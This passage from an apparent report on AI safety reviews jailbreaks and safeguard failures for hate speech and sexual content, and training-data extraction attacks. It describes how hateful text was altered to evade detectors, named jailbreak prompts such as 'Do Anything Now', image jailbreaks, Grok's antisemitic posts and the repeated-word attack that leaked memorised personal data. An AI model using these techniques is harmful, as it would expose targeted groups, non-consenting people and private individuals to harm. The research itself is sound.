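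GPT-5-nano gave 315 replies that were neither hateful nor refusals, and gpt-oss-20b gave 316. Both counts are close to the 306 prompts that asked for something positive or neutral without a jailbreak, which suggests that both models refused almost every request inside a jailbreak, including requests for friendly text.

The rerun shows that OpenAI's models now resist two old, public jailbreaks, but they may still be vulnerable to new ones. The fan-fiction prompts described earlier usually got the models tested in 2026 to produce discriminatory text, and Claude Fable 5.1 was comparatively weak in the category that includes hate speech.

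### Automated hate campaigns

Someone who wants to post large amounts of machine-written hate speech on a website also has to get it past the site's own detector. Shen and colleagues simulated this with 120 hateful texts that three detectors had all flagged. They used five programs that alter a text until the detector no longer flags it, by misspelling words, replacing them or rephrasing whole sentences. The most effective program replaced about one word in nine, and on average 97% of its altered texts got through. It needed between 200 and 330 queries to the detector for each text, which the site's operators might notice. The researchers therefore trained a local copy of the detector and tested alterations on it, which made the process 13 to 21 times faster.

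Becker and colleagues confirmed the pattern but found the original figures somewhat too high. Six of the 120 texts already passed one detector's cut-off before they were altered. With a fresh random sample, success rates fell by about six percentage points on average. Some of the successes had also changed the text's meaning. Of ten rephrased texts aimed at Perspective that the team read, five no longer targeted the same group and four were no longer hateful. A newer version of OpenAI's moderation filter did slightly better than the old one.

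At least one real campaign needed no jailbreak because its model had no safeguards. Shen and colleagues describe GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously racist section of the forum 4chan. Bots using it posted about 15,000 messages there in one day, around a tenth of that day's total. These figures don't measure how much harm such posts add to what people already write.

### The Anti-Defamation League's tests

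The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has tested chatbots several times since 2025. Most of its tests measure whether a model recognises and rejects antisemitic ideas, not whether an attacker can make it write them.

ADL's *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025) measured how far versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama agreed with various statements, querying each model 8,600 times. All four showed some bias, and Llama scored worst. The method is closer to an opinion survey than to a test for hate speech, and it covers views about Israel whose classification is disputed.

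ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports a broader test of six models between August and October 2025. It covered more than 25,000 interactions, including questions, long conversations, document summaries and images. Claude scored 80 out of 100 and Grok came last with 21, as Swindle reported in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. The researchers modeled the prompts on those of ordinary users, and some models still produced antisemitic video scripts in response to fairly simple requests. Under the definition used here, those were safeguard failures, not jailbreaks.

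The models did worst at summarising documents. They sometimes set out the arguments for a hateful theory without indicating that it was harmful, which ADL counted as a failure. This standard seems too strict for some uses. A historian who asks for a summary of an antisemitic pamphlet wants to know what it argues, and the summary doesn't endorse the claims if it attributes them to the pamphlet's author, although presenting them as facts would be a real failure.

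ADL's *The Safety Divide* describes a test that does involve jailbreaks. Researchers sent ten prompts, ten times each, to 17 open models, and to GPT-4o and GPT-5 for comparison. Some prompts sought antisemitic text and others sought dangerous information, such as how to obtain untraceable guns. The score for each prompt was

score = a × R + b × (1 − E) + (1 − a − b) × (1 − H),

where R is the share of replies that refuse, E the share that use an evasive disclaimer and H the share that contain harmful content. The weights a and b varied with the prompt. Microsoft's Phi-4 did best among the open models in the main results, with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 did worst, with 57. A request for Holocaust denial produced harmful content in 14% of cases, and no open model refused a prompt about an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

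ADL measured R, E and H mainly by searching for keywords. Its list of harmful words includes "racist" and "sexist", so a reply that explains why a claim is racist could lose points. This may partly explain why GPT-5 scored only 75 while the older GPT-4o scored 94. ADL also notes that OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o would refuse. gpt-oss-20b scored 99 by declining nearly everything, and ADL left it out of most results. ADL calls the study exploratory and acknowledges that keyword searches lose context.

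The ADL also concluded that open models are "easily" manipulated. JTA's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* (2025) questioned that word, pointing out that the researchers had used long and elaborate prompts. But inventing a story takes no technical skill, so most people who want to try the attack could do so. The test cannot show how often someone would get antisemitic text from these models by accident.

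### Tay and Grok

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and learned from the conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, in some cases by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted that the company had overlooked this kind of abuse. Tay was much simpler than a modern chatbot, but the attack fits the definition of a jailbreak because users wrote messages designed to get past Microsoft's filters.

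On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. Musk said the next day that Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate. In its apology on 12 July, xAI instead blamed a change to the code that passes instructions to Grok's account on X. The change was active for 16 hours and restored old instructions that told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said that these instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts and that the underlying language model was not at fault.

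The two explanations are compatible, since some users did goad Grok. But by xAI's account, an ordinary thread containing extremist posts could be enough to make Grok post hate, and a chatbot that does so without a disguised request has not been jailbroken. The July instructions worked much like the system prompt that testers used in 2023 to assign personas to ChatGPT, in that whoever writes the instructions can loosen the model's behaviour for every user at once. The July change cannot explain all of Grok's weaknesses, because the ADL tests in which Grok came last began in August, after xAI had removed the instructions.

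### Why hate is hard to measure

Developers originally built most hate detectors from posts written by people. Shen and colleagues found that how well these detectors work on machine-written text depends on which model wrote it. They measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses hate or flags harmless text. The detector Perspective scored 0.68 on posts by people and 0.88 on text from GPT-3.5, but only 0.62 on text from GPT-4. One reason is that jailbroken models often produce profanity even in friendly text. More than half of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, against 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective judged only 46% of GPT-4's harmless texts correctly.

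Detectors also react to the names of groups. The word "gay" had the most influence on all three detectors that Shen and colleagues examined. In the rerun, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 others, including one whose speaker was glad to be gay. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the cut-off scores they had chosen, since the problem disappeared with the original study's data. The result is therefore weaker evidence against Perspective, but it also means that a study's choice of cut-off can determine whether a detector looks biased.

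Human raters also disagree, and more about some texts than others. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the HateBench raters scored 0.96 on text from GPT-4 and 0.61 on text from OPT, a small model whose output is often less coherent. In the rerun, GPT-5-mini gave the same label as the human raters on 86% of the original texts. It did better on texts about Christians and Mormons than on texts about Asian or Black people, so a study that relies on such a judge will measure hate against some groups less accurately.

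Implicit hate is the hardest kind to detect because it may contain no hostile words. Becker and colleagues cite SoftHateBench, a test made up of hostile arguments that comply with platforms' written policies. Many systems that catch explicit hate fail it. Longer instructions do not reliably help. When Patel and colleagues gave models the IHRA definition of antisemitism with all its examples, some did worse. Telling the models to check for sarcasm and to consider whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or warning about it helped more. Even so, the best model's F1 score was only 0.66.

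Most of these experiments used English. In March 2026, ADL's *Lost in Translation* tested GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 with eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran, in English and Persian. All four were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian. Gemini, for example, called a term meaning "Jewlike" an antisemitic trope in English, but in Persian it usually answered as if the question were about political science. ADL suggests that the word is a common pejorative in everyday Persian, and that Persian training text contains fewer explanations of why such language is antisemitic.

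The size of the gap is uncertain. ADL reports 800 replies, but asking four models eight questions ten times each in two languages would produce 640. The researchers mostly read machine translations of the Persian replies, and a native speaker checked only 20. Some of the differences they list, such as missing citations and outdated news, are unrelated to hate. The direction of the result is still plausible, because Becker and colleagues cite similar failures in South-East Asian languages, where detectors struggle most with slang and implicit hate.

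## Sexual content

AI companies forbid hate speech to every user, whereas their rules on sexual content depend on who appears in it, who is reading and which company runs the chatbot. "Pornography" is too broad a word for these rules because it covers four different things:

- erotica, meaning explicit fiction about invented adults;
- sexual role-play, in which the chatbot plays a character who has a sexual encounter with the user;
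- sexual material about real people who have not consented to it, such as a photograph that software has altered to make a woman look naked;
- sexual material involving minors, whether real or invented.

Erotic fiction may harm nobody. Sexual role-play is also fiction, but the user takes part and can continue it for months, so it raises questions about emotional dependence. Non-consensual sexual material harms someone outside the conversation, and Legal Service India notes that victims often learn of an image only after it has spread.

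### What companies and the law allow

The table compares OpenAI's Model Spec, Google's policy of December 2024 and Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025.

| Kind | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | US and British law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotica about fictional adults | Only in artistic, scientific or similar contexts | Banned if meant for sexual gratification, with artistic and educational exceptions | Banned | Mostly legal for adults |
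| Sexual role-play | Same rule as erotica | Same rule as erotica | Banned | Mostly legal for adults |
| Real people without consent | Banned | Banned | Banned | Publishing intimate images is a crime |
| Minors | Banned without exception | Banned | Banned | Realistic images are illegal |

OpenAI also distinguishes between writing a text and working on one that the user supplies. As the blogger thezvi explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the model may transform a user's erotica, for example by translating it. A novelist can therefore get help with an explicit chapter that the model would refuse to write from scratch. Sexual content involving minors is the only category that OpenAI forbids the model even to transform.

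Grok is more permissive than Claude. Its terms of service warn that replies may include "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence" if users choose certain features or write suggestively, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Ordinary use of Grok may therefore include explicit scenes that would require a jailbreak on Claude.

The law is much stricter about real people. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. British law forbids sharing them, and a 2025 act made it an offence to create them. These laws cover images, so explicit text about a real person is restricted mainly by the companies' own rules, though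 it may still break laws on harassment or defamation.

US federal law treats a computer-generated sexual image of a minor as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from a photograph of a real child, and British law treats realistic computer-made images like photographs. Testers therefore can't lawfully check the safeguard against such images by trying to produce them, as they do with other safeguards. Companies rely heavily on detection instead. In November 2026 OpenAI released a tool for finding child sexual abuse material, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that the tool also covers AI-generated images and is free to vetted organisations.

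OpenAI evaluated the tool on images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT. With it, OpenAI found nearly as many abuse images as before while sending 48% fewer images to human reviewers, and the share of reviewed images that showed abuse roughly doubled. The doubling follows from the 48% reduction, because finding the same number of abuse images among 52% as many images raises their share by a factor of about 1.9. The tool spares reviewers many harmless images, but the evaluation does not show that OpenAI now catches more abuse.

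### Why erotica is a common motive

Erotica is popular and legal for adults, yet several of the best-known chatbots refuse to write it. A user who gets past the refusal can tell at once whether the attempt worked, because they only have to like the story, whereas an extracted phone number has to be checked to see if it is real.

Some users also believe the rules permit what they are asking for. One complained on OpenAI's user forum, in a post titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, that the chatbot ruled out explicit content even though the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised erotica for adults. Users who think a refusal is a mistake may feel entitled to work around it.

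Logs of real conversations show the size of the demand. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WILDCHAT* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses. They ran every message through OpenAI's moderation filter and a second detector, Detoxify.

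At least one of the two detectors flagged 10.46% of users' messages and 6.58% of the chatbots' replies as toxic. Both detectors flagged only 3.73% of the messages and 2.50% of the replies. The researchers read some of the messages that only one detector had flagged and judged most of them toxic, so the higher figures are probably more accurate.

Sexual messages made up 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged, and about one in 19 of all user messages. "Toxic" is a poor name for many of them, since the filter flags sexual text even when it isn't hostile to anyone.

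The service probably attracted more of these requests than ChatGPT itself did, because it was free and needed no account. OpenAI's filter flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of real chats. It flagged 0.16% in ShareGPT, which consists of conversations that users chose to share, and people are presumably less likely to share sexual ones.

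Zhao and colleagues also looked for jailbreak prompts that users had copied from the internet and reported the seven most prominent. The last column shows the average number of uses per user.

| Prompt's nickname | Uses | Users | Success rate | Uses per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 61.82% | 18.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 15.83% | 4.4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68.34% | 5.7 |
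| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 65.91% | 10.0 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 60.78% | 7.3 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38.42% | 4.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71.16% | 6.1 |

Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan, whose names advertise sexual content, together account for about two-thirds of the 9,845 uses. Do Anything Now, a general-purpose persona, had the most users, but each of them used it far less often. This fits the idea that many people try a famous jailbreak out of curiosity, while those who want erotica keep coming back.

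The success rates are less informative. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if either detector flagged the reply. The detectors recognise erotica by its vocabulary, but they miss forbidden replies in polite language, such as instructions for a crime. Do Anything Now may therefore have worked more often than the reported 15.83%. The researchers also didn't compare each prompt with a plain version of the same request, so some of the successes may not have needed a jailbreak.

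All these prompts are from 2023 and 2024, and the models have changed since then. Even within the study, the share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, which the researchers attribute mainly to an OpenAI update that month. In the 2026 fan-fiction study, however, fictional framing still obtained sexual content more than half the time.

### Role-play on Character.AI

Character.AI is a platform where users design characters for themselves and others to chat with. It has more than 20 million active users and 18 million characters. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, collected the descriptions of 5.8 million of these characters and analysed 2,468 of them, the 1,468 most popular and 1,000 chosen at random. They also read 2,078 posts from Reddit forums for the platform's users.

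Many users wanted romantic or intimate role-play that resembled romance novels. The typical character was a young man with power over the user, and many of the intimate descriptions included violence or a power imbalance. Some users complained that the chatbots put more sex or violence into a story than they wanted, while many others complained of too little.

These complaints are hard to address together, because loosening the filter exposes more users to sexual replies they never asked for, while tightening it leads more users to look for a way around it. The researchers suggest that such platforms need new safety features. A setting that each adult could adjust would probably help more than a single limit for everyone.

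A description shows what a character's creator wanted, but the researchers did not analyse the conversations that followed. People who post on Reddit are also unlikely to be typical users, and 830 of the posts came from a search for discussions of addiction. The study is good evidence that both complaints exist, but weaker evidence of how common each is among all users.

Kieserman and colleagues also tested how the platform screens new characters. It blocked slurs and profanity by keyword, yet they found a public character whose description called him a paedophile. The platform had still not removed it several months after they reported it. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18.

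### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He said OpenAI could keep minors out and wanted to "treat adult users like adults". The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026 and delayed it again in March. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely.

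According to Android Authority, OpenAI confirmed the hold to the Financial Times and said it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding. The other reasons come only from press reports, and heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* notes that the Financial Times relied on anonymous sources.

According to sources summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), engineers found it hard to make models write explicit text reliably after training them to avoid it. When they trained on data that included sexual content, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which the engineers struggled to filter out. Advisers feared unhealthy attachments and harm to users' mental health. Some staff doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission, and some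 investors thought it offered too little revenue to justify the risk. TechSpot adds that investors had recently seen how damaging such a scandal could be when Grok users flooded X with images of digitally undressed people, including minors.

The system for estimating users' ages was another problem, but the reports describe its errors differently. The Next Web says that it misclassified about 10% of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* says that it mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder's figure is more relevant because an adult mistaken for a child only loses access. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so a 12% error rate could have given 12 million of them access to adult mode.

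ChatGPT's adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a stricter version that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

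If adult mode had launched, an adult who asked ChatGPT for an explicit story would have been using it as intended. Today the same person may need a jailbreak. With adult mode, a 15-year-old would have had to fool the age check instead of disguising the request. Researchers who measure attack success rates need to account for such policy changes. A test that counts all erotica as forbidden, as Contreras's did, would have recorded a sudden drop in ChatGPT's safety on the day the rule changed.

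The engineers' reported difficulties suggest that a company can't always change such a rule just by rewriting it. Refusal training seems to have taught the models to avoid sexual content in general, and training them to write some of it also brought back material OpenAI still wanted to forbid.

### Images

Chatbots that generate images have extra safeguards. *RISE* (2026), a paper on testing image models, lists filters that check the prompt, classifiers that check the finished picture, and training that makes a model less able to depict certain things. A prompt can get past a prompt filter by leaving out the words the filter looks for.

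In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent images. The model was GPT-5.4, OpenAI's second most recent release at the time. The prompt did not specify what the images should show, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which carried the BBC's story. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called the results "very gruesome, sometimes sexualised, sometimes both together". InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) adds that the researchers had made small changes to a widely known prompt template and that some of the images hinted at sexual crimes.

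OpenAI said it had investigated and "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", MyJoyOnline reported. It also said it had several layers of protection. Mindgard replied that further small changes to the prompt still produced such images. The BBC saw how the prompt worked but did not publish it, so the public evidence consists of press reports, which show that the safeguards could fail but not how often.

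The prompt counts as a jailbreak under the broader definition, because the researchers designed it to produce forbidden images. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, because it had no forbidden request to disguise. If someone had copied it without knowing what it did, the result would have been a safeguard failure, not a jailbreak. An input filter has little to detect in such a prompt, so the check on the finished image matters most.

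A month later, Axios reported that Mindgard had found a similar weakness in Grok. A simple prompt produced images of nude women and bloody body parts without explicitly asking for such content. Axios had reviewed the prompt.

In October 2026, Kern reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that researchers had bypassed OpenAI's and Google's filters for nude images, and that newer models might be more vulnerable than older ones. One possible reason is that more capable models understand indirect requests better, as Wei and colleagues argued about coded text. Comparisons between models also depend on who judges the images. *RISE*, which uses a language model to search for new attack strategies, describes automatic judgements of images as noisy, so people need to check the success rates.

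Images of real people are more serious, and making them has often taken little skill. In December 2025 people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis, according to Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025). They had traded tips on a Reddit forum for getting past the safeguards, and Reddit then banned the forum. A bikini picture is not explicit, so a filter that looks only for nudity would let it through. It is harmful because the woman did not consent, which software can't detect from the image.

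Grok caused a larger scandal around the same time. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers UK Investigation* (2026) records that the chatbot repeatedly produced sexualised images of real people, including children, despite measures to stop it. Britain's data protection regulator opened an investigation, partly because using someone's likeness this way can be a misuse of personal data. Some places banned Grok, and xAI changed how it worked.

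People who want such images may not need a jailbreak. AInauten's *Hugging Face is being used to easily undress women and children* summarises a test by the non-profit AI Forensics of nine leading image-editing models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Seven complied with simple requests to undress women, while ChatGPT and Gemini blocked them. This is consistent with the December reports, because a chatbot can refuse a plain request and still comply with a disguised one.

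### Hard cases

OpenAI's rules allow factual discussion of sex, including with minors, so a chatbot that refuses to explain contraception to a teenager is over-refusing. The word filters that catch erotica can cause this mistake, since health leaflets and explicit stories share much of their vocabulary. A user may also claim to be a teacher to get erotica. The chatbot can't check the claim, but it can give an explanation suited to a classroom, which serves a real teacher and is of little use to anyone who wanted erotica.

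Literary fiction is harder to judge because OpenAI permits erotica in artistic contexts without defining exactly what counts as artistic. A sex scene that changes how two characters see each other is easier to defend as art than one that could be cut from the novel without loss. But many good novels contain scenes that fail this test, and careful raters could disagree about the same page. Studies that report a jailbreak rate for sexual content should therefore state how they treated fiction. OpenAI's rules prohibit sexual depictions of minors even when the minor is fictional and the purpose is literary, though a novel can deal with child abuse and its consequences without such a depiction.

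Survivors of sexual violence may want help with a police statement, a letter or a memoir. OpenAI allows the model to work on an adult user's own account of an assault, for example by putting the events in order. Refusing could do real harm, because it treats the person's experience as obscene. If the abuse happened in childhood, OpenAI's rules still permit non-graphic references to it in a survivor's story, but the model may not write or edit a sexualised description. The model can help record what happened, when and who was there, and suggest that the survivor take a detailed statement to the police or a lawyer.

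## How models memorise text and how memorisation is proved

Researchers need more than a resemblance to the original to prove that a model has recalled a text from its training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which concerns what the model's weights hold, from extraction, which concerns what the model outputs. People often confuse the two.

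Extracting a long passage from a model proves memorisation, because text that came from neither the prompt nor a web search must have come from the weights. But a model may also have memorised passages that nobody has found a way to extract. Researchers can't simply read stored text off the weights, so they usually measure memorisation by extracting what they can, and their figures tend to be minimums.

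### Ruling out other explanations

A model can output a familiar passage without having memorised it. Short, common phrases often match a book by coincidence. A chatbot may also copy from the prompt. If a user quotes the first line of a Harry Potter novel and asks for it back, the chatbot will repeat it whether or not the book was in its training data. A chatbot with web search can copy from a page it finds, so testers have to switch search off before they attribute a match to memorisation.

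Text that a model builds from its prompt can be mistaken for memorised text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* gave models detailed plot summaries of book excerpts and counted every match of five or more words with the book, leaving out five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt. Cooper objects that a summary still supplies names, events and their order, from which a capable model can rebuild a short phrase it never memorised. For 24 of 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported that the model had memorised between 20% and 51% of the book, although no single reply matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. Cooper helped to develop rival measures, but his objection is sound, and he accepts that the paper's longest matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine evidence of memorisation.

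The best safeguard against such errors is a negative control: running the same test on text the model can't have seen. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on a novel published after Meta had finished collecting the training data. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every 50-token passage had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of appearing in the model's output.

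They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The only passages it reproduced were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had presumably learned these from other sources. Extracting a passage therefore shows that a model memorised the words, but not where it learned them.

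### The 50-token test

The standard test for memorisation has four steps:

1. The researcher takes 100 tokens in a row from the training data.
2. The model receives the first 50 as its prompt.
3. It continues the text, always choosing the most likely next token. This is known as greedy decoding.
4. The passage counts as memorised only if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model outputs s when given p.

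The 50-token minimum, about 37 English words, comes from measurements of how much text can match by chance. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared a large training dataset with news articles written after the dataset was created. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and the paper doubled that number to be safe.

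A long match doesn't prove memorisation by itself, because some long passages are easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues tested a model from the GPT-Neo family on passages from its training data, and it completed 40% of them. GPT-2, a similar-sized model trained on different data, completed about 6% of the same passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Nasr and colleagues therefore excluded highly repetitive output. A long random code can be convincing evidence even if it is much shorter than 50 tokens, because a model is very unlikely to guess it.

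### The probability of a whole passage

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The chance that it outputs a whole 50-token passage is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each calculated on the assumption that the model has got all the earlier ones right:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

The table shows what happens when every token has the same probability. The last column uses the formula for repeated tries given earlier.

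| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Tries for an even chance of seeing the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | about 134 |
| 0.8 | 0.0014% | about 49,000 |
| 0.5 | less than one in a quadrillion | about 780 trillion |

A long exact match is strong evidence of memorisation because a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks quickly with length. In ordinary prose many different words could come next, so some tokens have low probabilities, and the product stays large only if probabilities are unusually high throughout the passage. In their work on books, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token.

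The standard test misses some memorised text because it checks only one output and counts only an exact match. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model had a 14.3% chance of continuing one passage exactly, but it failed the standard test because its most likely continuation differed slightly from the novel. That continuation, the exact one and another close variant had a combined probability of 35.8%.

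When the researchers also counted such near-exact matches, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from the model OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

A researcher with access to a model's weights can calculate the probability that the model will output an exact passage, without generating any text. Someone testing a closed chatbot usually has to collect replies and count the matches, which takes far more work. If a passage appears in 1% of replies, a tester needs about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

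### What makes memorisation more likely

Training pushes a model to predict the next token, and memorising a document is one way to predict its text perfectly. Many researchers still expected large models to memorise very little, because the models trained on huge datasets, usually went through each document only a few times, and predicted new text almost as well as their training text.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, found exceptions to this average. They generated 600,000 pieces of text with GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and looked for pieces that the model predicted suspiciously well. One method was to look for texts that GPT-2 could predict easily but an ordinary file-compression program could hardly shrink. These were good candidates for memorisation.

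The team selected 1,800 candidates, searched for them online and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data. They confirmed 604 distinct memorised examples. Of these, 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. The researchers could also extend one piece of code to 1,450 lines.

One web page in the training data repeated certain Reddit links many times, so the researchers could see how much repetition affected memorisation. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), reproduced every link they tested that appeared at least 33 times. The smallest version reproduced none unless the researchers supplied part of the link.

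The 2022 study by Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured three causes systematically in the GPT-Neo models:

- Repetition: the models rarely reproduced strings that appeared only a few times in the training data, and the rate climbed steadily as the number of copies multiplied.
- Size: a model with ten times as many parameters reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the test passages.
- Context: the largest model completed 33% of passages when the prompt contained 50 tokens of the original and 65% when it contained 450.

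A longer prompt helps to extract text that the weights already contain. The researchers deliberately included many repeated passages in the sample, so these percentages are much higher than for typical training text. Using a random sample, they estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

Larger models memorise more than smaller ones in the same family, but a larger model from another family may memorise less. The researchers found that OPT, a model with 66 billion parameters, reproduced a smaller share of the same dataset than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which had 125 million. OPT's developers had removed duplicates from its training data, but the data also differed in other ways, so the researchers couldn't tell which difference explained the result.

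Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that altered copies of a text, as well as exact ones, contribute to memorisation. They further trained four small models on data containing invented 100-token sequences and altered copies of them, then measured how reliably they could tell from the models' predictions whether a sequence had been in the data.

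A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced had 60% to 65% of the effect of an exact copy on memorisation, and a copy with half its tokens replaced still had 13% to 19%. Shared words mattered much more than shared meaning. Counting only exact copies could therefore underestimate how easily a model memorises a famous passage that websites quote with small errors.

Such altered copies are common. In SlimPajama, a dataset whose creators had already removed duplicate documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 that differed by about 10%. This limits what developers can achieve by removing duplicates before training.

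Memorisation also depends on the size of the dataset and the kind of text. *Hubble* (2025) compared models trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens to study "dilution", in which the same number of copies of a passage has less effect in a larger dataset. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that models memorised structurally complex text less often than simple text when the text appeared only a few times in the training data.

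### The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

The early experiments used models that continue text. When Nasr and colleagues gave open models short random snippets from Wikipedia, between about 0.2% and 1.4% of the tokens the models generated belonged to 50-token passages from their training data. The figure was 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that also continues text, but only 0.02% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chat model that then powered ChatGPT.

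Chat training had hidden the memorised text in two ways. Chat software inserts a marker after the user's message to show where the assistant's reply begins, so the model answers the message instead of continuing it. The model had also learned to avoid some continuations. When the researchers asked it to continue a passage about the BBC that it had memorised, it replied that it didn't have complete information.

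The team then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It typically did so several hundred times before switching to other text. Most of the new text was nonsense, but some came word for word from the training data. The model now produced memorised text 150 times as often as before, which implies that about 3% of its output was memorised. This rate was roughly three times that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The prompt contained no forbidden request, so it is a jailbreak only under the broader definition.

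The researchers spent $200 on queries and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. The longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters. Others included complete poems, paragraphs from novels, explicit text and computer code. They estimated that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte, but this is a rough guess based on how extraction grew for a much smaller model.

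OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team had to verify matches indirectly. They combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for every 50-token passage in ChatGPT's output. The search missed many matches. When they checked 494 outputs by hand with Google, they found text from the web in 150 of them, while the automatic search had found matches in only 70.

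The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for personal data and found memorised personal information in 16.9%. They counted names, web addresses and social media accounts as well as phone numbers and postal addresses, so the figure doesn't measure how often outputs revealed private contact details. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% contained details that also appeared in the nine-terabyte dataset. The details in the rest may have been invented or come from text the dataset lacked.

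The attack also revealed a weakness in the standard test. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% exactly, even though it had already produced all 1,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75%. A chatbot that passes the standard test may therefore still have memorised a lot of text, which an outside tester without access to the base model could easily miss.

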